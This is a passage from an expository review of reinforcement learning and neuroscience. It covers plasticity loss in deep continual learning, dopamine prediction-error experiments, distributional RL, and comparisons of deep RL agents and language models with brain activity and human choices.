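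An agent in a changing world would also have to retrain many times. Continual learning means learning new things throughout a lifetime without losing old skills or the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

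The first experiment involved no reward. A network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then did the same for thousands of other pairs, one after another. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, PPO controlled a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for moving forward efficiently. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The data an agent learns from changes as its behavior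 changes, even when its environment stays the same.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training:

1. The program updates all the weights as usual.
2. It scores how useful each hidden unit is. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights totalling 2 scores about 1, while a dormant unit scores 0.
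3. It considers only units that have gone a minimum number of updates since their last reset.
4. Among these, it resets a tiny fraction with the lowest scores. Each gets new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Its score is therefore also zero, and without the minimum age the program would reset it again at once. If 500 units are old enough and the rate is 1 in 10,000 per update, the program resets one unit about every 20 updates.

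With continual backpropagation, the picture network kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks, and the ant largely kept adapting. Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. But in their own experiments, L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero and involves no randomness, also preserved learning on the picture tasks. In the ant experiments, they combined continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularisation, because continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings.

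More recent results are mixed. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), a gentler way of resetting units kept a simulated ant at peak performance through 400 million steps of changing friction, while performance declined with earlier reset methods. But in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally did no better than the plain algorithm on simulated robots in changing environments. The paper suggests that performance was limited by instability rather than by a loss of plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to three control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but under the hardest conditions the main cause of failure was unstable TD learning.

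Researchers haven't settled the cause of plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that how random a PPO agent's actions are strongly affects how much plasticity it loses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related problem, primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its early experience. BBF's resets counter this on Atari. In one experiment, overtraining an agent on its first 100 steps held it back for hundreds of thousands more.

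Reward probably does not cause the loss of plasticity, since the picture network was trained without reward and still lost it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes agents that learned from reward without gradients. Their networks were changed at random, and the ones that scored well were kept. Dormant units did not accumulate in these agents, which suggests that training by gradients causes them.

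### Varied training and different networks

Systems trained without reward also learn shortcuts. Image classifiers, which are trained on correct answers, can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. As in Pong, the shortcut relies on a pattern that held throughout training only by accident. The most direct remedy is to train on many versions of a task, so that a system does well only by learning rules that work in all of them.

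This can take a great deal of variety. In 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that agents playing games with computer-generated levels sometimes needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on. The variety must also break accidental links, such as the one between the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, one of those games. The levels varied but the coin was always at the end, so agents learned to run to the end and still did so when researchers moved the coin. Delfosse and colleagues propose randomising rules and pictures during training, which takes little computing time with their fast simulator. Someone still has to decide what to vary, and the nine rounds of training in Go show how easily a defence can miss an attack similar to a known one.

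Changing the network or its input solves some of the problem. HackAtari used PPO to train agents on object masks, which hide the background and show objects as plain shapes. When Breakout's paddle and ball turned red, one of these agents went from 259 points to 256, while ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4. Both learned from reward, so the sensitivity to color came from how the network processed pixels. The same masks did not help when Frostbite's ice floes stopped moving, and the score fell from 290 to 4.

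In Pong with the lazy opponent, an agent that received a separate image layer for each kind of object scored 17, close to its original 19. An agent that received a list of object positions fell from 19 to −20, even worse than the pixel-based agents. Knowing that there are two paddles and a ball doesn't tell a learner which one to follow. People already know how balls move when they first play Pong, so they don't have to learn from the score which object to follow.

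## Recordings of dopamine neurons

Two learners can get the same score by different methods, as the altered Pong games showed, so behavior alone is weak evidence about how a brain learns. Recordings from neurons are more direct evidence, and the most important ones come from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and how strongly they connect. Many of these neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. The dopamine reward-prediction-error hypothesis is that the brain uses this signal to learn. It is the strongest biological support for the view that brains do something like reinforcement learning.

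### Bursts and dips in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes three patterns. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer changed the firing rate. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways. They responded the same way to juice and a morsel of apple, but a puff of air on the hand did not produce the same burst.

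A TD learner produces the same patterns. Suppose a trial has three stages: before the light, the wait between light and juice, and after the juice. The juice counts as a reward of 1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The value before the light stays at about 0 because the monkey can't tell when the light will come. The value of the wait starts at 0 and rises to 1 with training. The table shows the TD error at each change of stage.

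| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The bursts match the positive errors and the dip matches the negative one. Simpler explanations fail on at least one column. If the neurons signaled pleasure, they would keep responding to the juice after training. If they signaled any kind of surprise, they would fire more when the juice failed to arrive, but they fire less.

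TD learning was designed without using dopamine recordings, so its match to them is better evidence than its fit to conditioning experiments. Other laboratories have since found the same patterns in several species and with several recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the theory may need replacing.

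The calculation's weak point is time. To dip at the right moment, the neurons need some record of how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the cue, but admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that a fixed set of timers for every possible stimulus would not scale. In their model, the brain learns its representation of time along with everything else.

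### Blocking and the causal test

A recording can't show whether the bursts cause learning or only accompany it. One test of this uses blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, followed by the same food. When the light later appears alone, the rat hardly responds, although food followed the light every time. If rats simply linked events that occur close together, they would have learned about the light. Rescorla and Wagner's formula explains the result. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

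If dopamine bursts carry the prediction error, an artificial burst when the food arrives should undo the blocking. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013).

1. Rats learned that they could get sugar water at a port while a tone was playing.
2. A light then accompanied the tone, and the same sugar water followed. In some rats, the team had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to laser light, and a one-second train of laser pulses excited these neurons as the sugar arrived.
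3. Finally, the light came on by itself, without sugar.

On the first test trial, these rats spent more time at the port than two control groups, one that received the laser pulses but had no light-sensitive neurons and one that received the pulses between trials instead of with the sugar. The difference shrank over the next two trials, and the average difference over all three fell just short of statistical significance. The team also checked whether the laser had merely made the sugar more attractive, which would have created an ordinary prediction error. Rats that received the stimulation while drinking one of two equally liked flavors did not come to prefer it.

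In another experiment, the team replaced the sugar with plain water. The control rats soon lost interest in the tone, while rats that received a burst with the water largely kept responding. A day later, without any laser, these rats still reached the port sooner than the controls, but the difference in how long they stayed there had disappeared.

Steinberg and colleagues showed that an added burst is enough to produce learning. But a laser makes many neurons fire together at a rate the experimenter chooses, so natural bursts may work somewhat differently. The test also doesn't show whether the rats learned that the light was good or that sugar came after it.

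*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman et al., 2025) provides evidence for the first possibility. Mice chose between actions to obtain a reward that consisted only of stimulation of dopamine neurons and a sound. Neurons in the striatum, the main region that receives dopamine, came to represent the value of each action.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

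Ordinary TD learning estimates the average reward. Distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed in the 2010s, estimates the whole range of possible rewards. One version does this with many units that learn from the same rewards but differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises.

Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance. An ordinary unit settles at 5, where the upward and downward corrections cancel. Now take a unit that weights positive errors four times as much as negative ones. Its prediction V stops moving when

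0.5 × 4 × (10 − V) = 0.5 × 1 × (V − 0),

which gives V = 8. A unit with the opposite weighting settles at 2. If the cue always led to a reward of exactly 5, all three units would settle at 5. The spread of their predictions therefore distinguishes a gamble from a sure thing with the same average. With many units and many different weightings, the predictions together describe the full distribution.

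Unlike ordinary TD learning, this theory predicts that the same drop of juice will make some dopamine neurons fire more and others fire less. For example, a reward of 5 after the uncertain cue is 3 below the optimistic unit's prediction and 3 above the pessimistic unit's.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The amount at which each neuron switched from firing less to firing more was stable. Estimates from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises switched at larger amounts, as the theory requires.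 From the firing rates, the team reconstructed a good approximation of the rewards the mice had been receiving.

Most of the mice had too few recorded neurons to analyse separately, so the evidence that optimists and pessimists coexist depends heavily on the one animal with the most. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* (2020) found that dopamine signals resembled TD errors across the striatum, but with a positive or negative bias that depended on the region. Some of the variety may therefore reflect where a neuron sends its signal rather than a code for the range of rewards. In favour of such a code, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex also range from pessimistic to optimistic, and that a neuron's degree of optimism carries over to a new set of pictures.

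In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) wrote that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning", because the brain already uses it. The evidence is unusually good in one respect, since the prediction came from an algorithm that engineers had adopted because it improved their programs. But the evidence supports only this one technique. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson think the technique helps machines by giving a deep network a richer signal for forming its internal representations, and they speculate that it helps brains in the same way. But the worked example above needs only three numbers and no network, so finding optimistic and pessimistic neurons doesn't by itself imply that a deep network is learning from them.

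### A circuit that computes the difference

To compute a TD error, the brain has to compare the current value with the value a moment ago. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does this in mice. They first paired an odor with laser stimulation of dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, without giving any food or water. Over days of training, the dopamine neurons began to respond to the odor and responded less to the expected stimulation, and their activity dipped when the stimulation failed to come. These learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Over the same period, striatal neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor responded more and more strongly to the odor and kept responding until the stimulation was due, as neurons that represent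 value should.

The team then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Suppose this sets the value at 1 for a while and then back to 0, with no reward and γ = 0.9:

- when the stimulation starts, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9;
- while it continues, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1;
- when it stops, the error is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.

A circuit that measured only the change in value would return to its usual firing rate in the middle period. The dopamine neurons instead burst at the start, settled below their usual rate in the middle, and dipped sharply at the end. Stronger stimulation pushed the middle level lower, as the formula predicts. These mice had no training, so the comparison appears to be part of the brain's wiring.

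Campbell and colleagues estimated from the responses that γ was 0.53 per second. This is close to the 0.56 that another team had measured in mice performing a task, though a third team had found about 0.9. At 0.53 per second, a reward five seconds away would count for only 4% of its size. Animals clearly plan further ahead than that, so other neurons must discount less steeply or other systems must handle longer delays.

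These experiments relied on artificial stimulation, except for one that used natural rewards. In that experiment, silencing the nucleus accumbens with a drug made dopamine neurons respond much more to expected water and less to the odor that predicted it, but did not increase their response to unexpected water. This pattern should appear if the drug removes the prediction. Campbell and colleagues caution that natural behavior also involves other circuits, which could change how the system works.

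### Findings that a single TD error does not explain

In 2013, Mark Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A trained TD learner has no prediction error at any step of such an approach, because the value at each step already equals the discounted value of the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 1, for example, the correct values on the way are about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Some researchers took the ramps as evidence that dopamine signals value itself, or motivation.

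Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that TD errors produce ramps if the animal's sense of value rises more steeply near the goal. For example, with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the successive errors ramp up from 0.17 to 0.24 to 0.30. Normally the learner would correct these values until the errors disappeared, so this explanation requires a further assumption, such as a distorted sense of distance that prevents the correction. Campbell and colleagues found some support for it. While they gradually increased the activity of D1 neurons, dopamine rose above its usual level, as a TD error would.

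A broader difficulty is that dopamine neurons vary. Even in 1997, at least a fifth of the recorded neurons did not show the standard responses. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, these responses are clearest in the neurons that project to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens, while other dopamine neurons have different genetic profiles and activity. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found that information about rewards and about the animal's own behavior is spread unevenly across populations of these neurons.

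Even neurons that respond to reward don't all track the same quantity. *Reward Bases* (2024) reanalysed recordings from a monkey that preferred banana and juice to the other rewards on offer. A single error signal should produce similar bursts at the cues for large amounts of either, but the responses differed widely between neurons, and the firing rate of two neurons even fell. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain uses TD learning but learns a separate value for each kind of reward instead of a single overall value. This resembles Vamplew and colleagues' argument that an agent with separate rewards can switch quickly when its needs change.

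Learning about events that have no value is harder to reconcile with the theory. In sensory preconditioning, a rat first experiences two neutral cues, such as a tone and then a light. After the light comes to predict food, the rat also responds to the tone, although food never followed it. A simple TD learner would learn nothing from the first stage, just as it would learn nothing from Tolman's unrewarded maze runs. Yet *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release during that stage tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues.

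*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning, with and without reward. The rats linked the cues before the stimulation to whatever came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. This bears on the question that the unblocking experiment left open. The findings suggest that dopamine can help an animal build a model of which events follow which. They contradict the original hypothesis that dopamine signals only errors in predicting reward, but they are consistent with a broader one in which it signals errors in many kinds of prediction. An agent with a world model also learns from errors in predicting both rewards and other events, although its designers usually keep the two separate.

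### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, proposes a rival account without the forward-looking value estimate. In this account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what could have caused it, and dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its causes.

The forward and backward probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows it 10 times, and food never comes without the tone. The forward probability, that food follows a tone, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a tone preceded the food, is 100%.

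*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a 2025 paper by Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, describes the rule. The brain keeps a fading memory trace of each cue and compares the trace's average strength when rewards arrive with its average strength at all times. If the trace of a tone averages 0.8 at rewards and 0.1 in general, the difference of 0.7 marks the tone as a likely cause of reward. A constant hum might have a trace of 0.9 both at rewards and in general, so its difference is zero.

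Jeong and colleagues compared this model with TD learning in eight tests. They reported that the results contradicted TD learning and fitted their model in every animal. Floeder and colleagues later found that dopamine ramps appear when the gaps between trials are short relative to the trials, and any explanation of ramps has to account for this.

The newest evidence on this side concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six a day, 600 seconds apart. The first group began to lick at the tone after about 94 trials, and the second after about nine. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups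 needed about the same total time, so having a tenth as many trials in that time did not slow learning. The same was true of mice learning to expect a shock.

A standard TD model corrects a fixed fraction of its error on each trial, so once trials are far enough apart, both groups should need the same number of them. The backward-looking model predicts the rule because it adjusts more after each reward when rewards are rare. A defender of TD learning can make the learning rate α proportional to the time between rewards, which would fit the data without changing the TD error. But this would only describe the rule, which the backward-looking model explains. The finding also complicates any comparison of sample efficiency between animals and machines, because the number of trials is a poor measure of how much a mouse has learned.

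A test by Lechen Qian and colleagues favored the forward-looking account. Mice learned that an odor predicted a reward. The team then added extra rewards, which came without warning for one group and after a second odor for the other. In both groups, the original odor now preceded a smaller share of all rewards, so a backward-looking learner should weaken the association equally. A forward-looking learner should weaken it more in the first group, because unannounced rewards make reward likely even without the original odor, while the second odor accounts for the rewards that follow it. The association did weaken more in the first group.

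*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls the conclusion premature. If mice treat the two odors as partly the same cue, then some odor still precedes every reward in the second group, and the general link between odors and reward protects the original association. This reply keeps the backward-looking model by adding an assumption, which researchers could test with cues that mice are unlikely to confuse, such as an odor and a sound.

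Licking may also be an imperfect measure of learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that a dopamine burst prompts an animal to respond immediately as well as teaching it. A change in licking could therefore reflect the size of the current burst rather than what the animal has learned. Steinberg and colleagues' test of the light mostly avoids this problem because they gave no stimulation during it.

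### Whether the learner is a deep network

All of this evidence concerns the error signal, but the claim that deep RL is a good model of the brain also requires a layered network that learns from the signal. The most direct evidence for this is in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025). Liebana, Laffere and colleagues trained 40 mice to turn a wheel left or right depending on which side of a screen a striped pattern appeared on. Thirty mice learned the task, typically in 19 days, but they used different strategies. Some used the patterns on both sides, while others responded to only one, say the right, and turned left whenever it was absent. A mouse's early preference for one side predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

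The team recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum throughout training. A mouse that used only the right-hand pattern developed a dopamine response to that pattern but none to the left-hand one, although it chose correctly just as often on both sides. The signal reflected only the patterns the mouse had learned to use, whereas an ordinary reward prediction error would reflect all the available information, including the absence of the right-hand pattern. Stimulating dopamine after wrong choices likewise changed the mouse's later choices only for the pattern it used, while extra water after wrong choices affected its choices on all trial types.

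A small network with one hidden layer reproduced these learning paths, and a version without the hidden layer did not. In the layered network, the influence of a pattern on a choice is the product of two weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the other. If both are 0.1, the pattern has an influence of only 0.01, and each weight changes a tenth as fast as it would for the same error if both were 1. A mouse that happens to prefer turning right is rewarded more often when the pattern is on the right, so the connection between that pattern and turning right strengthens first and then learns faster than the other. Small initial weights also explain why the mice performed at chance for days before they improved. Without the hidden layer, the speed of learning doesn't depend on the current weight, so the neglected pattern catches up.

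This is good evidence that the mice were changing how they represented the task, not just attaching values to a fixed list of situations. But the "deep" network had only three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. The result also depended on how the units were connected. A fully connected version did not reproduce the data, although a larger network trained on pixels did produce similarly varied paths. The recorded dopamine matched the error that trains the model's second layer. The first layer learns from a different error, which combines all the inputs and matched the recordings less well.

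Researchers don't yet know how a brain could train earlier layers. Deep RL programs use backpropagation, which calculates each weight's share of the error using the connections that come after it. Suppose one hidden unit feeds the output through a weight of 2 and another through a weight of −1. After a positive error, the inputs to the first unit should grow stronger and those to the second weaker. A dopamine signal with the same value at both units can't specify these opposite changes, so the brain would need further information at each connection or a different learning rule.

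Recordings of the TD error alone can't show what kind of network learns from it, because the error is compatible with many kinds of learner. Schultz and colleagues matched their recordings with a simple weighted sum that had no hidden layer, and a single learned value is enough to produce the bursts and dips in the table above.

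## Learning models compared with human choices and brain activity

To study the learning system behind the dopamine signal, researchers build a complete model, give it a task that people or animals have performed, and compare its choices or internal activity with theirs.

### The case for simplified models

Botvinick and colleagues argue that deep RL can show how reward shapes an animal's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for what it perceives. A network trained to classify pictures represents pictures with the same label similarly, whereas DQN tends to represent Atari screens similarly if they mean similar things for the game. In monkeys, too, how prefrontal neurons respond to a picture depends on the task the animal has learned.

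In 2017 Francis Song and colleagues used reward to train a recurrent network, whose looped connections let its activity carry information from one moment to the next. The network learned to choose between different amounts of two juices, a task that monkeys had done earlier. Some of its units came to track the value of each juice and others the identity of the chosen juice, as neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex had. The results also suggested that a brain may need value signals to learn such a task but not to perform it, which would be hard to guess from recordings alone.

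Neuroscientists often object that deep RL is far too simple to be a model of the brain. In *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience*, Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues (2026) say reviewers have told them that backpropagation is biologically implausible and that the models ignore genetics and specific brain structures. They accept both points, but reply that a model, like a map, is useful because it leaves things out. They study mental illness by damaging a deep RL agent's network in ways that resemble changes seen in patients. The damaged agents behaved somewhat like people and animals with depression or schizophrenia, and researchers can make such changes far more easily in a program than in an animal.

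This is a fair defense of leaving out synapses and genes, but a model can still be wrong about what it includes. If a model represents people as slowly updating stored values, and they don't learn that way, it is wrong at its own level of detail.

### A fast learner inside a slow one

Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind described the most influential deep RL model of the brain in 2018. The model depends on meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow training produces a network that can learn quickly without further changes to its weights.

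1. The network is recurrent, and at each step it receives its previous action and the reward that followed.
2. It trains on many related tasks. In one version, each task is a pair of levers with new payoff probabilities, and the network has 100 pulls before the next pair arrives. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.
3. The researchers freeze the weights and present a new pair of levers. The network tries both and settles on the better one, using only its changing activity to remember what has happened.

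Suppose that in every task one lever pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network pulls the left lever once and gets nothing. A Q-learner that starts both levers at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the left one to 0.45 and leaves the right one at 0.5. But a learner that has picked up the structure of these tasks can infer that the left lever has only a 10% chance of being the good one, which raises the right lever's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Training can build this inference into the network's activity because the inference earns more reward over the 100 pulls.

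Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works like this network. Dopamine would slowly train its connections over many tasks, and prefrontal activity would do the fast learning within each task. This would explain why prefrontal neurons carry information about recent rewards and choices, which older models assigned to the dopamine system. It would also explain a 2010 result in which monkeys saw two targets that occasionally swapped values. Once a monkey had discovered the swap from one target, its dopamine neurons responded to the other according to its new value, although the monkey had not yet tried it. A simple TD learner has to try the second target before updating its value. The DeepMind network produced the same pattern of prediction errors because it had learned how the swaps work and used this to estimate values.

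Botvinick and colleagues think the same effect could produce exploration that looks more like testing hypotheses than random trial and error. They also describe cases in which model-free training produced something resembling planning. In 2024, Kristopher Jensen and colleagues extended the model by letting the network simulate sequences of actions before it acted. They used the extended model to explain hippocampal replay, in which neurons that fire when an animal is in particular places fire again in sequence while it is still.

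The theory accounts for several findings, which counts in its favor, but Wang and colleagues mostly fitted it to experiments whose results they already knew. The network also still needs a lot of data, but during earlier training. It learns a new pair of levers in a few pulls only because it has trained on a great many pairs, and it adapts only to tasks of the same kind. An animal would need a comparable history, from its own life or from evolution. Language models that learn a new game with their weights fixed also depend on earlier training.

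### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Deep RL can also show which abilities might develop without being built in. In 2023 Erik Wijmans and colleagues used rewards to train simulated robots to reach a given point in a building. The robots were blind and could sense only their own movement. Duarte and colleagues report that the team found units in the recurrent network that responded to collisions. The team also found activity resembling a map, though nobody had designed a map or rewarded the robots for making one.

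Duarte and colleagues conclude that recurrent connections are sufficient for mental maps to emerge. That is too strong, because the network also had long training on tasks in which remembering the layout helped. The experiment shows that reward for reaching places can produce a map, but not that animals get their maps this way. The rats that learned mazes before they ever found food suggest that animals don't need such reward to form a map.

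Another well-known result depended even less on reward. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position by giving it the correct answers. Some of its units began to fire at regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells in a mammal's entorhinal cortex. The researchers used reinforcement learning only afterwards, to train an agent that used the grid-like units to find its way and take shortcuts.

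### Brain scans of people playing video games

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. For *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people for 4.5 hours each while they played Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. The team trained a separate DQN on each game without human data. They ran the screens each person had seen through that game's network and recorded the activity of its hidden layers. They then fitted a weighted sum of this activity to some of the scans and tested how well it predicted the rest.

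The predictions worked best along the dorsal visual stream, a pathway from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe that helps guide action. In all but one participant, they beat predictions from the raw pixels, from the players' movements, from a network trained only to compress the images, and from a DQN trained on a different game. A simple classifier using the network's activity also correctly identified whether a player was moving left or right 84% of the time in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

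To check what the layers represented in Pong, the team recorded the positions of the paddles and the position and speed of the ball in each frame, then tested whether frames that were similar on these measures also produced similar activity. The correlation was about 0.54 for the DQN's last two hidden layers and only 0.06 for the raw pixels. The players' brain activity also matched these measures. The DQN and the players had therefore both extracted the objects that matter in the game, but they could still use them differently, since some Pong agents steer by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

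In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) asked whether better agents make better brain models. They scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro and compared three agents. The table shows each agent's training and its average score in Breakout, where the participants averaged 69.5.

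| Agent | Frames of training | Breakout score | Prediction of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60 million | 43.1 | baseline |
| Ape-X | about 800 million | 469.8 | almost no better than DQN |
| SEED | about 40 billion | 768.4 | clearly better than both |

Ape-X played far better than DQN but wasn't noticeably more brain-like, so skill alone doesn't explain SEED's advantage. That advantage came mainly from SEED's last hidden layer, which follows a recurrent memory that the other two agents lack. It was larger in parietal and premotor areas than in early visual cortex. Memory is the most likely cause, but SEED also had a different training method and 50 times as much data as Ape-X.

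Forty billion frames is about 21 years of play at 60 frames a second, while the participants practised each game for 35 minutes before the scan. A network can therefore develop representations like a person's through a very different course of learning. Scans of people who have already practised can support deep RL as a model of how a brain represents a game, but they provide little evidence of how the brain learned to do so.

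### Scans taken while people learn

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied learning using brain scans of 32 people playing unfamiliar games. Each person played six games, with nine one-minute levels per game, and had to work out the rules. The objects were plain colored squares. The team compared eight language models that write out their reasoning, the theory-building program EMPA, EfficientZero V2, and a model-free descendant of DQN.

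The language models were closest to people in how many steps they needed before their first win on a level, while the deep RL agents needed orders of magnitude more. The language models also predicted brain activity about ten times better across all the groups of regions the team examined. In the visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models and less than 0.015 for the best deep RL agent. Shuffling the order of the model's activity substantially reduced the match.

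A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. fMRI is noisy, and the team notes that studies of people listening to stories get similar values. But because no two players produced the same game, the team couldn't easily estimate how well a perfect model would do. An untrained language model did about as well as the deep RL agents, which suggests that training on the games did little to make the agents more like the players' brains.

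The language models' advantage also isn't evidence that they learn as people do. For the brain comparison, the models saw each moment of play separately and produced no reasoning. Cutting their record of past observations to a tenth or removing hints about the rules barely changed the result. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match with brain activity reflects how the models represent the current state of a game, not how they learn or plan. The model that behaved most like people also wasn't the one that best predicted their brain activity.

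Two other studies support the same conclusion, but they have different weaknesses. In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the same scans with models that process pictures as well as text. These models reached an average correlation of about 0.03 across the cortex, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for a deep RL agent. However, the team represented the agent only by how often it chose each action in a run, and EMPA by eight numbers per frame, so the comparison hardly tests what the agent's hidden layers contain. In *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Super Mario Bros. and compared them with players' scans. They call the match brittle, and according to Botos and colleagues it was close to that of untrained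 networks.

These results are evidence against deep RL trained from scratch as a model of a person starting a new game. They are less clear evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because developers of reasoning models use it after pretraining. Botos and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning.

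### Learning from reward without reinforcement learning

Psychologists have usually fitted people's choices with much smaller models, such as a table of values with a learning rate. Many researchers took the good fit of these models as evidence that people learn by updating values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with a total of 594 people and found no evidence of value updating.

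The participants included children, young adults, patients with schizophrenia and healthy older adults. In each block, a participant saw between two and six pictures, one at a time and in mixed order, and learned which of three keys went with each. After every key press, they saw whether it was correct. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. With two pictures, people were nearly perfect after a few trials, but with six they improved gradually.

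The number of pictures matters because working memory, which holds information in mind briefly, has a small capacity. A slow reinforcement learner that stores values has no such limit. Collins and others had therefore explained the results with a model that combines the two, relying mostly on working memory with two pictures and more on reinforcement learning as the number rises. This model reproduced the learning curves well.

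Collins then compared how often participants who made an error had already pressed each of the two wrong keys for that picture. Someone who learns from errors should mostly press the wrong key they have tried less. People did this when there were few pictures, but with six pictures the tendency vanished in four of the five datasets that included that condition. In two datasets, late errors in the largest blocks were more often ones that people had already made repeatedly.

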